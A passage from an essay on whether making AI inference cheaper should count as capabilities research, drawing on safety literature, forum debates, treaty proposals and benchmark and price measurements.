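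### From a lower cost to a more capable system

Nobody has unlimited money, and even the richest developers are short of chips. People therefore get the capability that a fixed budget can buy rather than peak capability, and cheaper inference increases what that budget can buy.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* describes how, as the cost of training a model to a given standard falls, more people can afford to reach that standard, and those already spending money can reach a higher one. The same should hold for running models, because a user with a fixed budget is in much the same position as a developer with one. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests falls about 73-fold a year. Better chips and smaller models account for part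 of that fall, so not all of it is due to efficiency research.

A model that costs less to run can do more on the same budget, through more attempts, longer reasoning or more copies. The earlier bug-fixing example shows that this can match the effect of improving the model itself. Each attempt at a solvable bug costs $1 and succeeds 20% of the time. Suppose a training team raises the success rate to 36%, while an efficiency team halves the original model's running cost. With $4 per bug, the training team's customers get four attempts, and their chance of a fix is 1 − 0.64⁴, or 83%. The efficiency team's customers get eight attempts, and their chance is 1 − 0.8⁸, which is exactly the same because 0.64 is 0.8 squared.

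Everyone would call the training team's work capabilities research, but customers who see only their bills and their repaired software cannot tell which team they are paying.

The equivalence has limits, even with an automatic test to pick out the successful attempts. More training might enable the model to fix some of the bugs that it could never fix through more attempts alone. An owner who was already spending $40 on each bug would fix almost no additional bugs with cheaper attempts, but might fix many more with a better model. Someone who worries only about what the best-funded developers can do at any price has a principled reason to resist this step. For everyone else, it is hard to see why the two teams' work belongs in different categories.

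The gain is also general. Hendrycks and Mazeika show why that matters by plotting the accuracy of image-recognition models against their skill at anomaly detection (noticing inputs unlike those they have seen before). The two tend to rise together, so a method that raises accuracy will usually improve anomaly detection too, but it leaves the model no safer than ordinary progress would have made it. Cheaper inference looks similar. If inference costs half as much, a company can afford to monitor twice as many of its agents' actions, but the agents can also take twice as many actions for the same money. If the company divides its budget as before, it still checks the same share of actions.

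This reasoning applies to methods that make everything cheaper. A method that cut only the cost of adversarial training would be different, because it might persuade more developers to use a protection they now avoid. Hendrycks and Mazeika count lowering the cost of safety features among the indirect ways to reduce risk. A compression method that worked only on monitors could also reasonably count as safety research. None of the four main techniques is specific to safety in this way.

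The last argument is about how safety researchers should spend their time. Some say they need to advance capabilities to study the problems of advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of important and tractable problems don't require it, and that safety researchers can let others improve capabilities and then use the results. In their view, a problem is more likely to be neglected if solving it does little for people's economic interests. Inference efficiency is unlikely to be neglected, since companies with inference bills in the billions will pay for methods that lower them.

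This is good advice, but it doesn't support counting efficiency work as capabilities research. It shows that a safety researcher could probably do something more useful, which would also be true if they were designing a better spreadsheet. It also weakens the claim that the research is harmful, because one more paper changes little in a crowded field. Hendrycks and Mazeika left their own box empty partly for this reason.

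### Why benchmark accuracy misses efficiency gains

Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest checking a method for capabilities externalities by testing its effect on measures that correlate with general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet (a standard image-recognition test) or scores in Atari games.

This test gives speculative decoding an externality of exactly zero. The result for 4-bit quantization may even be slightly negative, in which case a researcher would record a small loss of capability for a method that lets the owner generate four times as many tokens for the same money. Yet both methods belong under "efficiency" on the X-Risk Sheet.

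Accuracy alone should not determine whether research counts as capabilities research. It only approximates what people could do with a method, and it was a better approximation in 2022. In late 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which uses extra computation to think before it answers. Since then, a benchmark score has meant little without the number of tokens used to achieve it.

A better measure would be the score at a stated budget. Let *S*(*b*) be the score that a model reaches when its owner spends *b* on each task. If a method cuts the running cost by a factor of *k* without changing the output, the score at the same budget becomes *S*(*kb*), and the externality is

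*S*(*kb*) − *S*(*b*).

In the bug-fixing example, halving the cost raises the number of fixes at $4 per bug from 41 in 100 to 58, so the externality is 17. At $20 per bug, the model already fixes about 69 of the 70 bugs it can ever fix, so the externality is less than 1. The size of the gain depends on how much extra tokens still help, and Ruiloba Portilla finds that scores on real benchmarks eventually level off. For a method that changes the output, such as quantization, the researcher would have to measure the new scores directly. The researcher should also report how many tasks a dollar buys, because a score per task doesn't reflect an owner running twice as many copies.

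The list is itself far too broad. It includes helpfulness, informativeness and carrying out clear instructions, so a lot of ordinary alignment research would get a tick too. A 2% saving also gets the same tick as a tenfold one. The list works well as a prompt to look for an externality, and scores at several budgets would then show its size.

### Proposals to slow AI down

People who want to slow AI development by rule can't leave the definition of capabilities research vague, because companies would have to comply with it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how much of their computing power goes to capabilities research. It includes anything with "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also helps safety, and one of its main examples is experiments to improve algorithms. An experiment with a new KV cache design would seem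 to qualify. The computing power later used to serve customers with that design would not, because the paper puts it in a separate category. Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses a scheme that would give companies a reason to agree on safer algorithms even if these were ten times less efficient. Under such a scheme, companies would give up efficiency for safety, much as they might give up raw ability.

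The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, would go much further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt that might last decades. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also restrict research because, they argue, better algorithms would otherwise make up for the limits on computation. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls threefold every year.

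Article VIII of the draft names four kinds of restricted research:

- training methods that would greatly increase capabilities or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems"
- decentralized training, and training designed to evade the thresholds
- advances in making AI chips
- the design of "more performant or more efficient AI chips"

The list does not include software that makes a finished model cheaper to run. Halving the cost of inference with a new chip would be restricted research, but doing it by compressing the KV cache might not be. However, the list only gives examples, and the commentary on the article is broader. Scher and colleagues write there that the prohibition would have to cover all research that might make AIs more efficient to train or increase their capabilities, including "advances in the algorithms used in pre-training, post-training,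 and inference".

An inference method that gets better answers out of a model clearly falls under that wording. A method that only makes the model faster does so only if a lower cost counts as an increase in capabilities, which is the point in dispute. Under the draft, a technical body would decide such cases and could revise its decisions. If it prohibited a line of research, signatory governments could not fund, teach or publish it.

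Given the drafters' aims, that body has good reasons to include speed-ups. The drafters call future innovations that "make much better use of inference" a major risk to the agreement. They would also let anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash fits on four H100s, so an unmonitored group could run four copies. Every further gain in efficiency would let the group do more unobserved. But the drafters also want people to keep the benefits of existing AI services, which cheaper inference would increase.

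They could be relaxed about inference partly because, as of August 2025, it wasn't obvious that running existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. A year later, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Scher and colleagues had already written that if AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would need to control inference as well as training.

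## The case against counting it as capabilities research

Opponents of the classification can accept that cheaper inference makes AI more useful, and even that it makes AI more dangerous. They object that "capabilities research" is a misleading name for the work, and that safety researchers who accept the name will tend to avoid working on efficiency.

### The model stays the same

Speculative decoding doesn't change the probability of any possible answer, so it can't enable a model to design a dangerous virus if the model couldn't do so at any price before. It leaves peak capability unchanged, and some concerns are about peak capability. Someone who worries about the first model able to escape human control is mostly worried about a developer that has just spent billions on training. The price per token is unlikely to stop that developer from running the model on the tasks it cares about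 most.

A well-defined measure of general capability supports the same conclusion. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examines whether popular safety benchmarks measure safety or just how capable a model is. Its title is the paper's term for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. The paper collects the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). It then rescales each benchmark so that the models' scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

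They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighting of the 12 benchmarks along which the models differ most. A model's capabilities score is its weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂,

where each *z* is the model's rescaled result on one benchmark and each *w* is that benchmark's weight. Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others, so this single number captures about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Llama-3 70B scores 4.58, for instance, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scores −7.56.

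Finally, Ren and colleagues checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark follows their ranking on this score. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the correlation was 81%, so a developer could improve its result just by training a larger model. For sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's own opinion back to them, the correlation was −67%, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. They also compared the safety results with the amount of computation used in training.

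Now suppose that an operator cuts the cost of running one of these models without changing its output. Every *z* stays the same, apart from chance variation between runs, so the change in the score is

*w*₁(*z*₁ − *z*₁) + … + *w*₁₂(*z*₁₂ − *z*₁₂) = 0.

The measured capability gain is zero whether the cost of inference falls by 10% or 99%, because the calculation doesn't include money, time or tokens. The model's training compute and safety benchmark results don't change either, so nobody could use those results to present the saving as a safety advance. By this measure, a pure cost cut is neither capabilities research nor safety research, and an opponent of the classification could reasonably ask for a third category.

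The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the 12 benchmarks record whether answers are right, so no weighting of them could register a change in cost. Ren and colleagues didn't set out to show that cost is irrelevant. They write that if performance and security were as entangled in ordinary computing as they are in AI, "mere speed enhancements might be misrepresented as security research". In that comparison, speed is the counterpart of capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who co-wrote the paper, had also put efficiency on the X-Risk Sheet's list of general capabilities two years earlier.

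A component like this also depends on which models and tests go into it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a similar analysis of AI agent safety benchmarks and two capability measures. The first component captured 48.7% of the variation, or 40.8% using ranks instead of raw scores, and it changed when the researchers left out Meta. They declined to treat it as a real underlying factor. The component in *Safetywashing* is much stronger, but it describes the chat models of 2024, which didn't spend hours on a task.

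The argument also doesn't apply to sparse experts or the cache designs that developers build in during training, because these produce a different model, which may well score higher.

### How wide the category becomes

The gain at a fixed budget, *S*(*kb*) − *S*(*b*), does not depend on where a saving came from. A better chip, a better compiler (the software that turns a model's calculations into instructions for the chip) or cheaper electricity counts in the same way as a better method of compressing the cache. If power makes up a tenth of running costs, halving its price saves 5%, and a solar farm that achieved this would have the same capabilities externality as an engineer who made the model's code 5% cheaper to run.

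In the bug-fixing example, the owner could fix as many extra bugs by spending $8 on each instead of $4 as by halving the cost of an attempt. A company that doubles its budget per bug therefore increases "capability" in this sense as much as a research team that halves the cost of inference, yet nobody would call the budget increase capabilities research.

A category this wide gives poor guidance, because differential technological development is hard to practise when much of the economy counts as work to slow down.

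Some advocates accept the wide category, or much of it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, covers research on AI chips as well as on algorithms. If computing power drives progress in AI, it makes little sense to restrict algorithms and let chips improve freely. These advocates can still sensibly exclude cheap electricity. AI chips and KV cache compression are useful for little besides AI, but cheap electricity is useful for almost everything, so restricting it would do enormous harm for a small effect on AI. They can also exclude the bigger budget, because it isn't research.

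That is a good answer, but it classifies research by weighing benefits against harms and relies little on the meaning of "capability". Someone who thinks this way might as well skip the classification and ask directly how much a piece of research helps and how much it speeds up AI.

### The 2023 exchange on capabilities externalities

One side of a forum debate in early 2023 made this proposal. The debate, in the comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, was about whether safety researchers should avoid work that also improves capabilities. The person arguing against avoidance was apparently Paul Christiano, who had led early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, and the person arguing for it was apparently Dan Hendrycks of the X-Risk Sheet.

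Christiano thought avoiding all such work would be a bad idea. He complained that people seemed to use "capabilities" to mean "anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term", which he called a really fuzzy definition. Under that definition, a lot of safety research would count as capabilities research. Companies hesitate to deploy models that are unreliable or confidently state falsehoods, so research on robustness or honesty makes those models more valuable.

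He proposed to score work roughly as

safety progress − *X* × acceleration,

where acceleration is how much sooner powerful AI arrives because of the work, and *X* is the rate at which one is willing to trade the two. He compared a project that yields 1 unit of safety and no capabilities with one that yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities, where a unit of either takes about the same labour to find. Somebody who ranks projects by the ratio of safety to capabilities has to choose the first, since its ratio is infinite. Christiano preferred the second. If his units of capabilities stand in for acceleration, the second scores 10 − *X* and the first scores 1, so his preference holds for any *X* below 9.

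Christiano also estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even an extra 10% of people working directly on capabilities would probably add only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress depends so much on computing power. These figures imply that a careless safety researcher speeds up AI less than a third as much as a full-time capabilities researcher. Christiano called this a rough argument and said that people should look at the facts of each case.

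Hendrycks agreed that the goal is to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, but he distinguished that goal from the rule researchers should follow when making choices. Researchers are uncertain about the effects of their work, face strong incentives to make models more capable, and are good at finding reasons for what they already want to do. He therefore thought they should aim for minimal externalities instead of calculating the trade-off each time, much as a doctor might refuse all gifts from drug companies instead of judging which ones are harmless. He also thought the rule would not restrict researchers much, because many topics, including transparency and anomaly detection, improve safety without improving general accuracy.

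His example of what happens without such a rule was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that an alignment team at OpenAI had trained with human feedback. He thought it made ChatGPT arrive sooner and so drew billions of dollars into AI. Christiano instead blamed the way OpenAI released ChatGPT. He pointed out that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant earlier and used it for research without attracting attention.

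Hendrycks replied to the charge of vagueness by saying that general capabilities are not the same as commercial value. He included efficiency in his list of general capabilities.

Christiano's numbers are reassuring about a safety group that compresses the KV cache because it can't otherwise afford to run a monitor, but not about a team that works on compression all year. That team's members belong with the people in the 3% estimate, whatever their motives. Christiano had more sympathy for the view that safety researchers shouldn't deliberately improve capabilities in order to study advanced systems sooner. He also thought extra researchers add little partly because computing power is important, and efficiency research is meant to get more out of that power. His estimates date from a time when people did nearly all AI research themselves.

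Hendrycks's rule has a different problem. He wanted researchers to avoid externalities "measurably", but speculative decoding scores zero on the measure he and his colleagues published the following year. A researcher who applied the rule using that measure would go ahead with something on Hendrycks's own list of general capabilities.

### The overhang argument

Another argument is that even though efficiency work speeds up AI, avoiding it could backfire by creating an overhang, a gap between what people could do with their resources and what they are doing. If a large gap closes quickly, progress comes in a jump. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates the worry with a hypothetical five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities, during which chips continue to improve. When the ban ends, developers can train models with far more computing power than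 before.

Efficiency methods could pile up in the same way. Suppose researchers could find one method a year that halves the cost of inference. If they publish as they go, a given budget buys twice as many tokens each year, and after four years it buys 16 times as many. If they hold back and a company works out all four methods in the fourth year, the 16-fold increase arrives at once, and companies and governments will have had no practice with the stages in between. Altman argued similarly for gradual releases in *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, saying society should start adapting while the stakes are still relatively low.

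Christiano had used the argument to defend his work on human feedback. Without that work, he wrote, people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be slower at first but more abrupt later. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a reply from the AI safety company Conjecture, objects that closing an overhang is another name for discovering capabilities sooner. It also warns that small early gains have large effects later because progress compounds.

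The point about compounding is weaker than it sounds, as a commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* explained. If capability grows exponentially at rate *k*, a one-off gain of a fraction *g* brings every later milestone forward by ln(1 + *g*)/*k*. With capability doubling every year, a 1% gain brings each later milestone forward by about five days, even a decade later. But Conjecture also argues that these accelerations add up if every alignment researcher excuses them in the same way, and the arithmetic supports this. A hundred separate 1% gains bring each later milestone forward by more than 16 months.

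Whether the overhang argument succeeds depends on what happens after the gap closes. Another commenter argued that closing it early is clearly good if somebody would almost certainly have closed it anyway and if doing so early doesn't lead to further gains, for example by attracting investment. Inference efficiency probably meets the first condition, given how much money it saves companies, but it probably fails the second, because cheaper tokens bring in customers whose money pays for more research.

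The argument doesn't need conditions this strict, because a benefit can outweigh a harm that isn't zero. In a comment on Conjecture's post, a defender of the argument, apparently Christiano, suggested how to weigh the two. Suppose that making AI a year more advanced in appearance today brings powerful AI forward by only half a year, because the easy discoveries have already been made and other things, such as building chips, still take time. The world loses a year now and gets half a year back later. Close to the arrival of dangerous AI, safety researchers would have more realistic systems to study. If that makes a year then worth two ordinary years, the two effects cancel out.

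The assumption that progress slows down afterwards is plausible for some efficiency methods. If DeepSeek shrank its cache again by the same factor as it has since its first model, only about two bytes per token would remain. Historical evidence gives the assumption less support. AI Impacts looked for overhangs in other technologies and found none. A commenter who had studied past technological trends also reported, from very preliminary data, that large advances didn't seem to slow later progress.

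Even the argument's defender thought that faster AI progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3. He claimed only that overhangs make it less harmful than it seems, and he added that the effect varies with the kind of research. Holding back an idea is especially futile if others can adopt it quickly once they want to. Speculative decoding works on finished models, so others can adopt it more quickly than a new design that requires training a model from scratch.

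## How much more a model can do when running it gets cheaper

The two sides first disagree about how much more a model can do when it becomes cheaper to run. Its owner can use the savings to run it more times on a task or for longer on each attempt. Either can turn weak results into strong ones, but on some tasks neither helps much.

### Repeated attempts

The bug-fixing example relied on a general formula. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

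1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts will succeed is about 64%. If the cost of an attempt falls by a factor of four, the same money buys 200 attempts, and the chance rises to about 98%.

Extra attempts only help an owner who can tell which one succeeded. Of 200 attempts, about 4 will be right, so an owner who picks one at random still has only a 2% chance of success. Even a fairly good checker may not be enough. If it accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, and the owner uses the first answer it accepts, the chance that this answer is correct is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or 29%, however many attempts the owner pays for. With this checker, going from 50 attempts to 200 raises the overall chance of success from 28% to 29%.

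Some tasks have an almost perfect way to check the answer. A programmer can run a program's tests, a computer can verify a formal proof, and a hacker can see whether a password worked. Legal briefs and business plans have no comparable check.

The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true across a set of tasks. An average success rate of 2% could mean that, out of 100 tasks, the model solves 4 on half its attempts and can't solve the other 96. In that case, it solves the same 4 tasks whether it gets 50 attempts at each task or 200.

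*Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports that a model with 14 billion parameters solved 7.7% of capture-the-flag exercises in one attempt and 9.6% in two. In these exercises, the solver has to break into a system and find hidden text. If every exercise had been equally hard, the second attempt would have raised the share solved to about 15%. The two results would fit a model that can solve about a tenth of the exercises and succeeds at each of those about three times in four, so cheaper attempts would help such a model little.

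### Longer reasoning

A model can also use extra tokens to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes. Over a wide range of budgets, scores often rise with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so that each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. If *g* is the gain from a tenfold increase, a fourfold cut in cost adds

*g* × log₁₀ 4 ≈ 0.6*g*.

If using ten times as many tokens would raise a model's score by 10 points, cutting the cost per token to a quarter would raise it by about 6 points for the same spending. Gaining another 6 points would take another fourfold cut.

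*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares working longer with making repeated attempts, using four agent systems on four benchmarks and budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It measures quality in Elo points, from the chess rating system, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget, because if one budget allows ten attempts and another allows one, the best of the eleven is ten times as likely to come from the larger budget. If running the model costs a quarter as much, the same money covers four times as many attempts, and the best of them has 4-to-1 odds, or an 80% chance, of beating the old best, provided that somebody can recognise which attempt is best.

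Every system kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but continuing a single session eventually helped less than starting a new one. Someone with a large budget therefore gets better results by splitting it across several moderately long sessions.

### Measured gains from larger budgets

The most detailed measurements come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They tested three generations each of Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 models, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They gave the models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, summarised earlier work when the context filled up, and allowed repeated submissions. In half the runs, they told the model whether each answer was right. The table gives the average gain over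 the largest budget evaluators typically use. A model counts as still improving if its score was rising by at least one point per tenfold increase in token budget at the end of the range.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Still improving at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer models |
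| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Some models |
| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some models |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |

On FrontierMath, the rule implies that a fourfold cut would add about 7 points. That estimate is very rough because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the 11.9 points came from a 78-fold increase, so a fourfold cut would add about 4.

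AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Evaluators already allow large token budgets on these benchmarks, which is why extra tokens can seem nearly useless for programming. A lower price would help a company that can afford only 1 million tokens for a software task far more than one that already uses 10 million, which would gain little.

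HealthBench is the clearest case in which working longer doesn't help. Giving the model more than 600 times the usual budget added almost nothing. Splitting the budget into ten separate attempts raised the share of questions solved from 50% to 78%, but McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of the ten answers was good, and a patient wouldn't know which one to trust.

Feedback also mattered on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9 points when it wasn't. Even the 9-point gain relied on generous scoring, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

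Newer models make better use of long sessions and gain less from separate attempts. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse when the researchers split the full budget across ten separate attempts. So the simple formula for repeated attempts is becoming a poorer guide to what models gain from cheaper inference, while longer sessions are becoming more valuable.

The largest gains are in cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. A model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. At that rate, a tenfold increase in tokens adds about 18 points, and a fourfold cut in the cost per token adds about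 11 for the same spending. A later study by McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on capture-the-flag tasks and found that all of them were still improving at 50 million tokens.

AISI also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, in hours of skilled human work. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. If the horizon grows smoothly between those budgets, cutting the cost per token to a quarter would multiply the horizon by about 2.5 for the same money, so a user who could afford 2-hour tasks could then afford 5-hour ones. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated, because the longest task in the suite was 12 hours in May 2026.

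The gain can also run out on the same suite. In May, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. Cheaper inference can't raise a score much once it is close to 100%, though it can still reduce the cost or help with harder tasks. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model had finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

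Extra tokens can also fail to help because the model is stuck on a bad plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes agents assigned to improve other AI models. On an easy mathematics benchmark, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents spent extra tokens refining their first strategy, even when the task needed a different one.

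Gains can also differ within a single field. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised success on hacking exercises but did not meaningfully improve results on a test of investigating attacks.

These results weaken the argument that the price per token hardly matters to a well-funded developer. If a model is still improving at 50 million tokens, nobody has yet seen its peak capability, even though that peak may not depend on price. But an average run at that budget cost AISI only about $10, which anyone with one important task can already pay. The price matters much more to someone with thousands of tasks, or with one task that needs thousands of attempts.

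### Falling prices and rising bills

The faster costs fall, the sooner larger budgets become affordable. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated the rate of decline from archived prices for April 2024 to November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the cheapest provider's price per token by the number of tokens Epoch AI had recorded when running the model on a benchmark. This gives the price of running the whole benchmark, which matters because newer models often cost less per token but use more tokens.

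They had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of software problems. The third benchmark was a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest. For each benchmark, they fitted the equation

log(price) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × logit(score) + *β*₂ × time,

where logit(*Y*) = ln(*Y*/(1 − *Y*)). The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further progress changes the score only slightly. *β*₂ shows how fast the price changes for a given score. In their main analysis, they left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score, since a customer who cared only about those two things wouldn't choose it.

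They then tried to separate technical progress from the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Anyone can offer an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The price of equally powerful hardware fell by about 30% a year, so they divided the open-weight trend by 1/0.7, or 1.43.

| Benchmark | Yearly price fall, all models (90% interval) | Open-weight models only | After removing hardware progress |
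|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32.2) | Too few models | Too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall a year, with better algorithms accounting for about 3-fold a year. The estimate for software is so uncertain that prices may not have fallen at all. The results also depend heavily on which models are included. With every open-weight model included, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that developers of the added models often had other goals, such as speed.

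Gundlach and colleagues' result is much lower than Ruiloba Portilla's 73-fold, and lower than an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 10 to 1,000 times a year. They say their estimate is lower than Epoch AI's because they counted tokens, started from a later date and included more models. The lower figure seems more trustworthy here, since users care about the cost of a finished task rather than the price of a token.

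Over the same period, the price of running the best model available on each benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This is compatible with falling prices for a given level of performance, because the best model kept changing. Suppose this year's record costs $1 and inference becomes 5 times cheaper over the next year. Matching that record will then cost 20 cents, but if a new record takes 15 times as much inference, it will cost $3.

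Developers have reached higher scores by using cheaper inference and spending much more money. On GPQA-Diamond, holding the price of the test fixed roughly halves the estimated rate of progress. The effect is much smaller for mathematics and software, where the fastest progress was only 12–14% faster than progress at a fixed price. Performance at a fixed price therefore improved rapidly on those benchmarks, but the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from cheaper inference rather than better training.

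Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found a similar split in prices per token. Prices of cheap models halved about every 1.1 years, while those of flagship models barely followed a trend. However, Du defines a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so models leave the category when their prices drop below that line. This alone would make flagship prices seem slow to fall.

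### Toby Ord and Epoch AI on the cost burden

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, thinks much of AI's recent progress came from spending more each time a model runs. In Ord's view, reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so the progress it brings raises the cost of every run.

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) estimates hourly costs for AI agents using a chart from METR, which measures the length of tasks agents can complete. Ord divided the cost of reaching a given task length by the hours a human would need. At their most economical, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 per hour of human work, compared with $120 for a software engineer. But OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage, and it failed half of those. Models that could handle longer tasks also tended to cost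 more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but warns that the chart covers few models and may overstate OpenAI's prices.

Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agrees that longer tasks can be expensive at first but argues that the expense doesn't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's small model o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million to match that score, at roughly a third of the cost. At the fastest rate Epoch AI considers, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

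Ord told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that cost reductions "will eventually hit a floor" at an unknown level, perhaps while a system is still too expensive for most uses. Epoch AI accepts that the trend might slow, because very small models may never have strong general abilities. It also concedes that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

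How long a high price lasts depends heavily on how fast costs fall. Suppose the first AI able to do some dangerous or valuable job costs $10,000 an hour. The price reaches $10 after three years if costs fall tenfold a year, after a little over four years if they fall fivefold, and after more than six if they fall threefold. Ord sees an advantage in a high starting price, since governments and researchers could study such a system before most people could afford it. Efficiency research shortens the time they would have to do so.

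The evidence favours Epoch AI on any particular ability, because the price of matching an old result has fallen fast. Ord has the better case about the newest abilities, which tend to cost more at first than earlier ones did. Neither can yet establish how long prices will keep falling. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord expected an appreciable slowdown only from 2027 and noted that a benchmark that ignores cost might not show the problem.

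If Ord is right that progress will depend more on inference, the case for counting inference efficiency work as capabilities research is stronger, because cheaper inference would remove one of the main limits on what AI can do.

### Cheaper tokens or better small models?

The four techniques account for only part of the fall in prices. A developer can also train a smaller model to do the work of a larger one, for instance by distillation, in which the small model is trained on the large one's output. This lowers the cost of a given result without making any existing model cheaper to run.

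Based on the estimates of Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms account for about 70% of the price fall on GPQA-Diamond and about half on the mock AIME, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. Hardware and competition account for the rest. These shares are upper limits on what the four techniques contributed, because "algorithms" includes distillation and better training data as well as all four techniques.

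Du credits software and model design, rather than hardware, with nearly all of the fall in token prices. But that share is a residual, the part of the fall that the measured inputs don't explain, so it could easily include shrinking profit margins. Du's own example shows how large margins can be. When DeepSeek released a reasoning model in early 2025, it charged $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1.

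In an earlier post, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues split algorithmic progress more usefully into two parts. One part reduces the number of active parameters needed for a given quality, through distillation, sparse experts and longer training of small models. The other reduces the cost per active parameter, through methods like speculative decoding and a smaller KV cache. They don't estimate how much each part contributed overall, but the cost per active parameter fell relatively little among high-quality models, which suggests that smaller and sparser models contributed more to progress in that group.

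Epoch AI's FrontierMath example supports the same conclusion. The whole saving came from a model that needed fewer tokens. The number of tokens fell by a factor of almost nine, but the cost fell only by a factor of three because each token had become nearly three times as expensive.

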